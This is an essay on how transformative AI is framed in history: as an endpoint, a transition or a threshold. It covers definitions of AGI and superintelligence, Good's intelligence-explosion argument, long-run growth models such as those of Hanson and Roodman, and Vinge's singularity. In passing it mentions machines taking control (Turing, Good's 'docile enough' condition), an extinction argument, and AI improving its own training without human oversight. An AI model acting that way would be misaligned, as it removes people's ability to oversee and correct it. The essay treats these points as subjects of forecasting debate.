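# Transformative AI as an endpoint, a transition or a threshold in history

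## The three framings and the claims that make them up

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes human society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Writers who expect it place it in history in three main ways. In the endpoint framing, advanced AI ends history through human extinction, the replacement of people by machines, or a final state of society that never changes. In the transition framing, it begins a limited period of change between two different conditions of society. In the threshold framing, humanity crosses a line once, and its situation afterward is different in kind.

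A framing is a way of describing an event that emphasizes some of its features and so suggests what to do about it. Each of these framings combines claims that can be true or false independently. For example, someone may expect an enormous change and still think it will take a century, or that people can plan for the world that follows. The claims depend on a few terms that writers use loosely and on one argument from the 1960s.

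### What "transformative" means

Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that sets off a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written as the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, prepared to make AI risk a priority. Karnofsky asked whether AI could compare with the most important developments in history. He picked these two revolutions, which in his view both brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization".

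That leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which an AI system can pass in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can perform, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
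- It can itself be the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

He thought that anything passing this test would probably meet the broad definition too, though neither strictly implies the other.

Both versions depend on AI's effects on the world, so the system need not be conscious, resemble a human mind, or even be good at most things. Open Philanthropy has also stressed that it has in mind a far larger change than people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a fourth industrial revolution.

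Defining transformative AI by its effects makes it hard to say when it has arrived. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that transformative AI would transform society some time after it is developed, because people must first deploy it and change how they work. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore date its arrival years apart, if one means a laboratory result and the other means a change in ordinary life.

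The word "transformative" covers changes of different sizes, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) sort into three levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. All three involve "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI would bring such change to a single domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. Transformative AI would bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore belongs to the radical level, which is also the level that most of the argument about AI and history concerns.

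In their scheme, even the lowest level is irreversible. Nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, and trying to do without electricity would kill a great many people. History continued after both, so irreversibility is weak evidence of an endpoint. An endpoint requires something stronger, such as the disappearance of humanity or the permanent fixing of society's main features, which many writers call lock-in.

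### AGI and superintelligence

Two other terms describe what a machine can do, regardless of its effects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about which humans and which tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, set the bar at the median human. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set it at a well-educated adult and used tests from human psychology to measure ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with zero for storing long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, so it rejects humans as the standard and favors measuring how fast a system adapts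 to new tasks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much the choice of definition matters. It examined the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against competing definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other kinds, including those that measure a full profile of mental abilities or the efficiency of learning. The result was undecided under economic definitions because there was not enough evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring, so another scorer might reach some different verdicts, but the definitions clearly measure different things. Some disputes over whether AGI has arrived are therefore about what the term means. Better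 models will not settle those by themselves, though a model that met every definition would leave much less to argue about.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, so a program such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, does not count. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers requires a system to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues compare superintelligence with organisations instead. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time.

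These definitions leave open what happens to people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines superintelligence by its abilities, then reports a separate argument that machines able to improve themselves and pursue their own goals would probably cause human extinction. That argument needs support beyond the definition. AI could also be transformative without being superintelligent or even general. Karnofsky's examples include systems that greatly speed up a few important sciences but remain weak elsewhere.

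### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Much of the expectation that AI will pass quickly from human level to something far beyond it goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
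2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before those words, which matter because they describe a future in which people no longer need to invent but are still around to enjoy the results. If the machine is not docile, the first four steps still hold, but the fifth no longer offers that assurance. An intelligence explosion could therefore lead to very different futures for humanity.

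The idea predates 1965. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to soon surpass human powers and at some point take control. In 1959, Good had already described machines designing better machines.

Chalmers reconstructed the argument to find where it might fail. He calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is superintelligent. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, each "absent defeaters" such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Good's reasoning supports the last premise. On this reasoning, each system creates one more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed margin, and enough of these steps produce superintelligence.

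Chalmers's argument for superintelligence depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggests that the thesis could fail if a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the halving continues forever, the gains compound to about 21 percent in total, and superintelligence never comes. The thesis could also fail if intelligent systems are not good designers, or if intelligence has an upper limit.

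The argument also implies little about time. A sudden explosion requires a further claim about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added in 1985. If computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and machines as fast as those computers take over the work, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Physics rules out an infinite series of doublings, and Genewein and colleagues note that growth of this kind normally flattens into an S-shaped curve long before such a point. They add that nobody yet knows where the flattening would begin for AI research done by AI. Chalmers allowed decades for each step beyond human level, so Good's reasoning is consistent with a change that lasts most of a lifetime.

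### Five questions

The three framings differ in how they answer five questions. These are typical answers, and few writers hold a whole column.

| Question | Endpoint | Transition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the change? | Total: human history stops, or nothing important changes afterwards | Very large, but comparable with earlier revolutions | A difference in kind between the two sides of the line |
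| What can anyone know about what lies beyond it? | The final state at most | A fair amount, by analogy with earlier transitions | Much about the approach, little about the far side |
| How long does it take? | Often a short time, but the length matters little | Years to generations | A moment or a brief passage |
| Can people reverse it? | No | Not as a whole, though many choices stay open on the way | No, once they have crossed |
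| What should people do meanwhile? | Prevent the end, or secure a good one | Adapt institutions and steer the change | Prepare before the line, or stay behind it |

How large a change is and how well it can be predicted are separate questions, though they are easily confused. In a conversation recounted in Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 memoir and cited by Chalmers, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching a "singularity" in history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". His claim was about size, but later writers have used "singularity" for a point past which prediction fails, for Good's intelligence explosion, and for growth that literally reaches infinity. Some company leaders now say that the singularity has already begun. A very large change can be easy to foresee in outline. Human extinction would be as large a change as any,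 yet it can be described in a sentence, whereas few people in 1990 could have said how the internet, a much smaller change, would affect people's lives.

The question of duration matters most for the threshold framing. Genewein and colleagues argue that the introduction of AGI may not cause a single step change, and that events might be better described as a series of transformative changes across science and technology. If they are right, several points could count as the threshold, and a person who prepares for one may be unready for the next.

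### Framings and forecasts

A framing is a claim about what sort of event transformative AI is, so two people can share a forecast of what will happen and when but frame it differently. Suppose they agree that by 2040 machines will do nearly all work and research, and that people will live on in comfort with little influence over events. One of them thinks of history as the record of human decisions and calls this the end of it. The other thinks of history as whatever happens to people and calls this a passage into a different kind of society. Checking more facts would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what counts as history.

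Good and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge come close to being a real case of two people drawing different conclusions from similar expectations. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which had about 35 years left. He opened his paper by asserting that human survival depended on building one early. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and warned that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended".

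Most current disputes mix the two. In 2025 two groups with opposed views published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and radically transforms the world. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, with no radical break in human history. The groups agreed about most of the next few years. Both expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks and the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025.

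Their remaining disagreement is partly about framing and partly about what will happen. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, calls the largest difference "paradigmatic" and explains it with a forecast that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself and become capable enough to make the other side's arguments about its limits irrelevant.

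One shared prediction already looks doubtful. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and found faster ways of multiplying matrices. The prediction can't be judged until early 2029. If it fails, that will count against anyone who expected slow progress in ability. It will count less against the gradual view of history, because Kapoor and Narayanan think the main obstacles are adoption and the need for experience of the real world. They do accept a test, though. According to the joint essay, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if AI that can do virtually everything people can do, better and more cheaply, is built and deployed within a decade.

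Many writers use more than one framing at once. Vinge announces the end of the human era, then asks whether people can guide events so as to survive, which treats the end as a threshold with something beyond it. Karnofsky writes of a transition, but he models it on two revolutions whose effects he calls permanent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who describes the industrial revolution as a "phase transition" after which the old rules of the economy no longer applied, making it both a long transition and a threshold. A person can also combine all three framings by expecting several decades of upheaval, with an irreversible decision partway through that leads either to extinction or to a stable society very unlike the present one.

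## Whether AI would break the pattern of economic and technological history

AI can break the pattern of history only if there is one, and writers disagree about what it is. A sudden acceleration would be a rupture if the world economy normally grows at a steady rate. But if growth has been speeding up for thousands of years, another acceleration would fit the pattern, and the steady growth of recent decades is the exception. Several people have tried to settle this by fitting curves to long stretches of the past, but their answers depend heavily on which curve they use.

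### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest attempts to measure the acceleration of progress. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he measured progress by the power obtained from coal. World coal output was rising, and by 1900 people got at least three times more power from each ton than they had in 1840, so he estimated that usable power had doubled every ten years. He found support for this in ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. At this rate, he wrote, every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power".

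Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams put dates on the process. He divided the history of thought into phases, each lasting the square root of the length of the one before. The Mechanical Phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The Electric Phase would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and the Ethereal Phase about four more, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, the limit would come in about 2025.

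The rule's results depend on the unit of time, which is a basic flaw. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the same calculation in months makes the Electric Phase last five years instead of seventeen. Adams presented the scheme as an imagined case and left it to physicists to find the right values. He was also unsure what lay past the limit. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of forces on a cosmic scale.

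### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long. He described history as a series of growth modes, with three in his preferred version. Within each mode, output doubles at regular intervals, and occasionally a much faster mode takes over.

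| Mode | Time for output to double | When it becomes the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last doubling time is an estimate of where growth was heading. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling roughly every 15 years. His model explains the gap between that estimate and the actual rate by treating industry as a complement to farming, so the new mode takes over slowly. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years and fits the data almost as well.

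Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the previous one. Hanson calculated that if the next transition is similar, the economy will start doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. This range is misleadingly narrow because it comes from only three past accelerations, one of them the change from the growth of animal brains to the spread of early humans. The simpler version gives a range from about two and a half weeks to four years. The timing is just as uncertain. One method puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Another puts it in 2067 or 2075, or as late as 2120 if the estimate is based on the growth of animal brains.

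Hanson also checked what his models would have forecast from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold in the following century. The simpler model gives 35-fold growth and the preferred model 22-fold. Adams's ten-year doubling, which was for power and not output, would have meant a 1,024-fold increase. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

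If Hanson is right that economic growth has come in distinct modes, people who extrapolated the growth of their own time would have badly underestimated what followed each transition. A long run of steady growth is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay steady. But two or three transitions cannot show that another is due, or that AI will cause it.

### Growth that reaches infinity

In Hanson's account growth speeds up in jumps. It can also speed up continuously, if a larger economy always grows faster than a smaller one. Let Y be world output, and let a and B be positive constants:

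dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^B, which rises as Y rises. (If B were zero, the rate would be constant and growth would be exponential.) Collecting the Y terms on one side and integrating from a starting output Y0 gives

Y^(−B) = Y0^(−B) − aBt

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes. When it hits zero, Y is infinite, and that happens at

T = 1/(aB·Y0^B)

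Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Because aY0^B is the starting growth rate, T equals 1 divided by the product of B and that rate. With B = 1 and a starting rate of 2 percent a year, output becomes infinite after 50 years. Steady growth at 2 percent multiplies output by only 2.7 over the same period.

| Year | Output with hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth rate | Output with steady 2 percent growth |
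|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 10% | 2.2 |
| 45 | 10 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 50 | Infinite | Infinite | 2.7 |

Output first doubles in year 25, halfway to infinity, and growth is still only 4 percent. Someone living then would have trouble telling this path from an ordinary boom. The timing also depends heavily on B. If B is 0.55 instead of 1, output that starts growing at 2 percent reaches infinity after 91 years instead of 50.

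The best-known forecast of this kind was about population rather than output. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, but the curve fitted the data well. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 still matches population from 1700 to 2000, but that population fell below the curve after 2000. The date forecast in 1960 has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive.

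Yakovenko replaces the old formula, in which population becomes infinite, with one that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. That date deserves caution because the new formula is symmetrical around the year the old one became infinite, which automatically puts the peak there.

### Roodman's model of world output

Population stopped following a hyperbolic curve because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Output might still follow one, since a rich society can keep investing in new ideas even if its population stops growing. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) therefore applies a hyperbolic model to world output since 10,000 BCE.

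The economic reason for expecting such growth is that many people can use an idea at once, so better technology makes everything else more productive. In a plain-language companion piece, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman imagines an economy in which one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, factories and skills would double output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4 units. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so growth speeds up. Each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises to 36.

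Roodman estimated B, the exponent that relates the growth rate to the level of output, at 0.55. In his model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side. Versions fitted to different data points give 2041 and 2060.

Roodman's main technical advance was in handling randomness. Earlier researchers usually drew a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors, so a plague or a war had no lasting effect in their models. In Roodman's model, random shocks arrive continuously and affect everything that follows, so an epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. He ran the model thousands of times to produce a range of alternative histories. In one of them output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has still not done so by 5000 CE.

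He had hoped that including randomness would give output a way to avoid becoming infinite, but it barely helped. Starting from the world economy of 2019, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. That figure assumes the equation is right, and most of the doubt is about that assumption.

Roodman's own checks give several reasons for such doubt. He fitted the model only to earlier data and compared its forecasts with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far above the middle of the forecast range, so the industrial revolution departed even from an accelerating trend. Output since 1990 was well below the middle of the range. The model also fails badly with output per person, which reaches infinity by 6600 BCE in the typical simulated history.

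Adding nineteen years of data, from 2001 to 2019, also delays the median forecast date of the explosion by sixteen years, from 2031 to 2047.

Poor data matter less than one might expect. Estimates for 10,000 BCE could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but when Roodman raised or lowered the early figures substantially, the median year stayed between 2043 and 2050. Still, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he conceded that the data are so bad that it is unclear whether sophisticated mathematics gives more insight than informal argument.

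### What an infinite forecast can mean

Output cannot be infinite, so the model must stop working by 2047, if it has not already. The date is therefore not a forecast of an event, and the useful question is what would make the model fail.

Roodman considers three things that the basic model omits. First, new ideas take time to spread, but the model treats their spread as instant. With this corrected, output no longer becomes infinite, but it can still become enormous. Second, people change how much they consume and invest when their circumstances change, but the model holds these habits fixed. Third, production uses up energy and natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that economic activity depletes, output shot upward as before, exhausted the resources and then collapsed to almost nothing.

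The same history is therefore compatible with a huge expansion and with a collapse. Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth. The mathematics supports the first conclusion better than the second, because AI does not appear in the equations. Roodman adds it since he can think of no likelier cause of such fast growth.

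### Exponential curves and S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also expects a singularity in the 2040s, but he bases his forecast on his "Law of Accelerating Returns", which Fisher and Severini (2025) describe in *Making AI Inevitable*. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-curve. He argues that a new technology then takes over with a steeper curve, and that the whole series adds up to exponential growth. He extends this law back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity humanity's destiny.

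An exponential curve never reaches infinity and has no special point. Kurzweil's date therefore depends on a separate judgment about when human and artificial intelligence will merge.

Kurzweil's most persistent critic is the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data on complexity Kurzweil had used. Modis holds that anything that grows under competition meets a natural limit, so he sees Kurzweil's exponential as the lower half of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the leveling off will take.

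It is hard to tell from past data whether growth is exponential or the early part of an S-curve. The standard equation for an S-curve is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While N is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. Even when N reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. Small errors in the early data can therefore produce very different estimates of K.

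Modis himself set the ceiling too low when he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005. He forecast that use would level off at about 72 percent of people, though he said the forecast was only notional. Fisher and Severini report that use in the United States is now around 92 percent and still rising. Internet use cannot pass 100 percent, but technology as a whole has no known ceiling, so an S-curve fitted to it is even less reliable.

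Kurzweil's position also has a gap, because nothing guarantees that a new technology will be ready each time an old one levels off. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity in the fields they studied was falling, and may be halving every 13 years. Progress can still continue if societies keep increasing their spending on research, as Roodman points out for computer chips. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than problems get harder.

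### Whether the dispute is about history or about AI

Fisher and Severini divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, who do not. Each view has a strong and a weak version.

| | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The change is inevitable (Vernor Vinge, Kurzweil) | The change is likely, if technology keeps advancing and superintelligence is possible (the philosopher Nick Bostrom) |
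| Skeptics | Nobody can usefully predict technology so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | Long-range forecasts are legitimate, but transformationalists use the wrong models (Modis) |

They argue that the camps disagree much more about how technology changes over time than about the technology itself. In their view, everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and how people would know, how far ahead people can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will outrun the bottlenecks that slow it. They think science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions.

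Hanson, Roodman, Kurzweil and Modis disagree about growth curves, but not because one of them knew more about computers. The two versions of Hanson's model have average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent, yet their forecasts for the next doubling time range from under two weeks to four years, and no laboratory result could have settled which version to prefer.

Whether AI would break the historical pattern of growth depends partly on bottlenecks, and much of that question is technical. Whether machines can be truly intelligent matters little here, since Karnofsky and others define transformative AI by its effects. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. If machines can do research, more output can again pay for more researchers and restore the loop, but if they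 can do only some of it, the work left to humans will limit how fast research advances.

There is no historical example of machines doing research on their own, so history cannot show which of these will happen, but experiments with AI can. Acemoglu, for example, argued that systems trained on human behavior would not do better than humans. That is a claim about machine learning rather than history, and AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 count heavily against it. Fisher and Severini are right that much of the argument depends on assumptions about history, but evidence about what machines can do will resolve some of the remaining disagreement.

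### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will bring gradual change. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from the later work of turning those methods into products, getting people to adopt them and spreading them through the economy. Companies can invent quickly, but diffusion is slow because organizations have to retrain workers, redesign jobs and change their rules, and in fields such as medicine they also need evidence that a system is safe.

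Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity. Owners who simply swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners had rearranged whole factories so that each machine could have its own motor. If AI follows this course, a system could do remarkable things in a laboratory years before it had much effect on national output.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) adds a longer list of precedents, including writing, the printing press, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the internet. None was a true singularity, because societies eventually absorbed each one into new laws and institutions. Makrehchi expects the same of AI in most respects but leaves room for rare, extreme outcomes. In every case, however, people did the adapting and kept control of further invention, so the list offers no precedent for AI that took over either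 role.

Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project disputes the claim that AI diffuses slowly, arguing that professionals such as doctors and lawyers took up chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their institutions. That is a fair point about adoption, but reorganizing a hospital around a chatbot is a much bigger change than asking one for advice.

A stronger objection is that an AI company can automate its own research without persuading anyone else to change. The people who invent the system also use it, so there is almost no gap between invention and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research also needs computing power, experiments and experience of the outside world, none of which speeds up just because the researchers do. Their distinction between invention and diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect delays in medicine or manufacturing, but a much weaker reason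 to expect them in software and AI research, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

### What growth figures reveal so far

The historical models imply growth rates that can be compared with actual growth. In Hanson's preferred version, growth in 2020 should be the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. A smooth hyperbola with Roodman's B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 grows by 6.5 percent in 2019 and 8.7 percent in 2026.

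World output has been growing at roughly 3 percent a year in the mid-2020s. Growth began to fall behind its accelerating long-term trend long before current AI. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that uses De Long's estimates, lists how long world output took to double. The doubling time fell from 1,000 years in the first millennium to 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-term trend.

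These figures are strong evidence that the economy is not already following a hyperbola toward the 2040s, but much weaker evidence about the effect of AI. If the old loop failed because output stopped producing more people, growth should stay slow until machines can replace the missing researchers. It could then rise quickly from an ordinary rate.

Other economic indicators have limits too. A survey of business adoption may count a company that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated its engineering. AI can lower costs without raising profits if competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers. National output figures can also leave out some of the benefit. Makrehchi expects the cost of tasks such as translation to fall toward zero, and the economist William Nordhaus has long argued that standard statistics understate gains in the quality and variety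 of goods.

Makrehchi proposes watching more direct signs, such as whether simple trends continue to predict how well AI systems perform. Makrehchi would take it as evidence of continuity if they did. This test is unreliable, because hyperbolic growth is also perfectly predictable until shortly before the end. In the example with B = 1, 1/Y falls in a straight line for all 50 years.

Another of Makrehchi's tests, whether AI systems substantially improve their own training and deployment without human oversight, is better suited to the dispute. Such improvement would bear directly on whether machines can complete the feedback loop between output and research, and it could become visible years before world output accelerates.

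## Whether anything can be known about life after superhuman AI

Even an accurate forecast of world output would leave open whether there will still be people, how they will live, and who will make decisions. Some writers think nobody can answer such questions in advance, because history and perhaps science will stop being a guide once minds greater than human ones direct events. They regard this loss of predictability as the break with the past.

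The claim that life after superhuman AI is unpredictable may mean only that the future will be harder to foresee than it used to be, which is easy to accept and changes few plans. If it means that nobody can foresee anything at all, it undermines almost every plan for superhuman AI, including plans to prevent a disaster.

### Von Neumann's remark

Von Neumann's remark about an approaching singularity survives only in Ulam's summary in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam's sentence refers to "some essential singularity" and does not mention intelligent machines.

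Both men were mathematicians, and "singularity" has a technical meaning in mathematics. At some singularities a function goes to infinity. Near an essential singularity, a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value within any region around the point, however small. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at z = 0. It grows without limit as z approaches zero through the positive numbers, but shrinks toward zero as z approaches through the negative ones. Someone who knows only that z is very small therefore knows almost nothing about the function's value. If Ulam had this meaning in mind, it suggests unpredictability more than runaway growth, though he may just have liked the phrase.

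Forecasts of history can fail even when no superhuman minds are involved. According to Ulam, von Neumann's detailed knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but after the war he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately.

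### Vinge's wall

Vinge first tied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, in a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. He compared the coming change to the center of a black hole and wrote that the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He was partly describing a problem for novelists, because he thought a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

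Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) contains a fuller argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology will create minds more intelligent than any human.
2. Those minds will then drive progress.
3. What they do will depend on thoughts that people cannot have.
4. People's models of the future therefore stop working at the point where such minds take over.

The third step requires a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. With enough time, people could in principle follow the reasoning of a fast human-like mind, so only a strongly superhuman mind would have thoughts they could not understand.

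In a 2001 interview, Vinge explained how his idea differed from von Neumann's. Both expected the future to become unknowable, but von Neumann attributed this to technological progress in general, while Vinge thought it would happen because something smarter than people would be doing the inventing.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is now about four years away. He expected that, as superhuman intelligence approached, automation would replace higher and higher levels of work and new ideas would spread ever faster. In replies to his critics in 1998, he added that the singularity was probably on its way if engineers began to get the performance they wanted from powerful computers by "non-deterministic, biological approaches" instead of conventional software engineering. Modern neural networks, which developers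 train on data instead of programming rule by rule, fit that description well. Vinge's "opaque wall" therefore applies only to the period after superhuman minds arrive, and he had some success in forecasting the period before.

### Three meanings of the singularity

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

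| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when technologies will arrive |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | The future after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable |
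| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, and AI rapidly becomes superintelligent |

The core claims support one another, but their strong versions tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that smarter minds will neither surprise anyone nor speed up progress. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim also conflicts with the strong Event Horizon claim, because it predicts what happens once such minds exist. A person can therefore accept that AI will improve very quickly and still reject the idea that nobody can know the result.

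Yudkowsky illustrates the Event Horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. The example also exposes a gap in the claim, because a beginner who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still safely predict that it will win. That prediction depends on knowing the rules and knowing that IBM built the program to win.

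### Vinge's partial retreat

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998, and 13 did. They most often attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas Vinge had usually found that people doubted whether machines could match human intelligence at all. Hanson argued that a creature that thinks at a human level can understand higher levels of thought at least in a general way, even if slowly. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many able people from thinking about the subject.

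Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He kept the strong claim as an intuition and defended a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also said that he had borrowed the term "singularity" from physics and mathematics to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed, and that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. The failure of a simple model is a much weaker claim than an absolute limit on prediction, since a better model might predict more.

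He even described a superhuman mind that people could partly imagine. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but a vast amount of unconscious work would give it extraordinarily good intuition.

In the email discussion that followed, collected as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. The complaint is fair, because this milder claim is very likely true but gives no reason to stop forecasting at any particular point.

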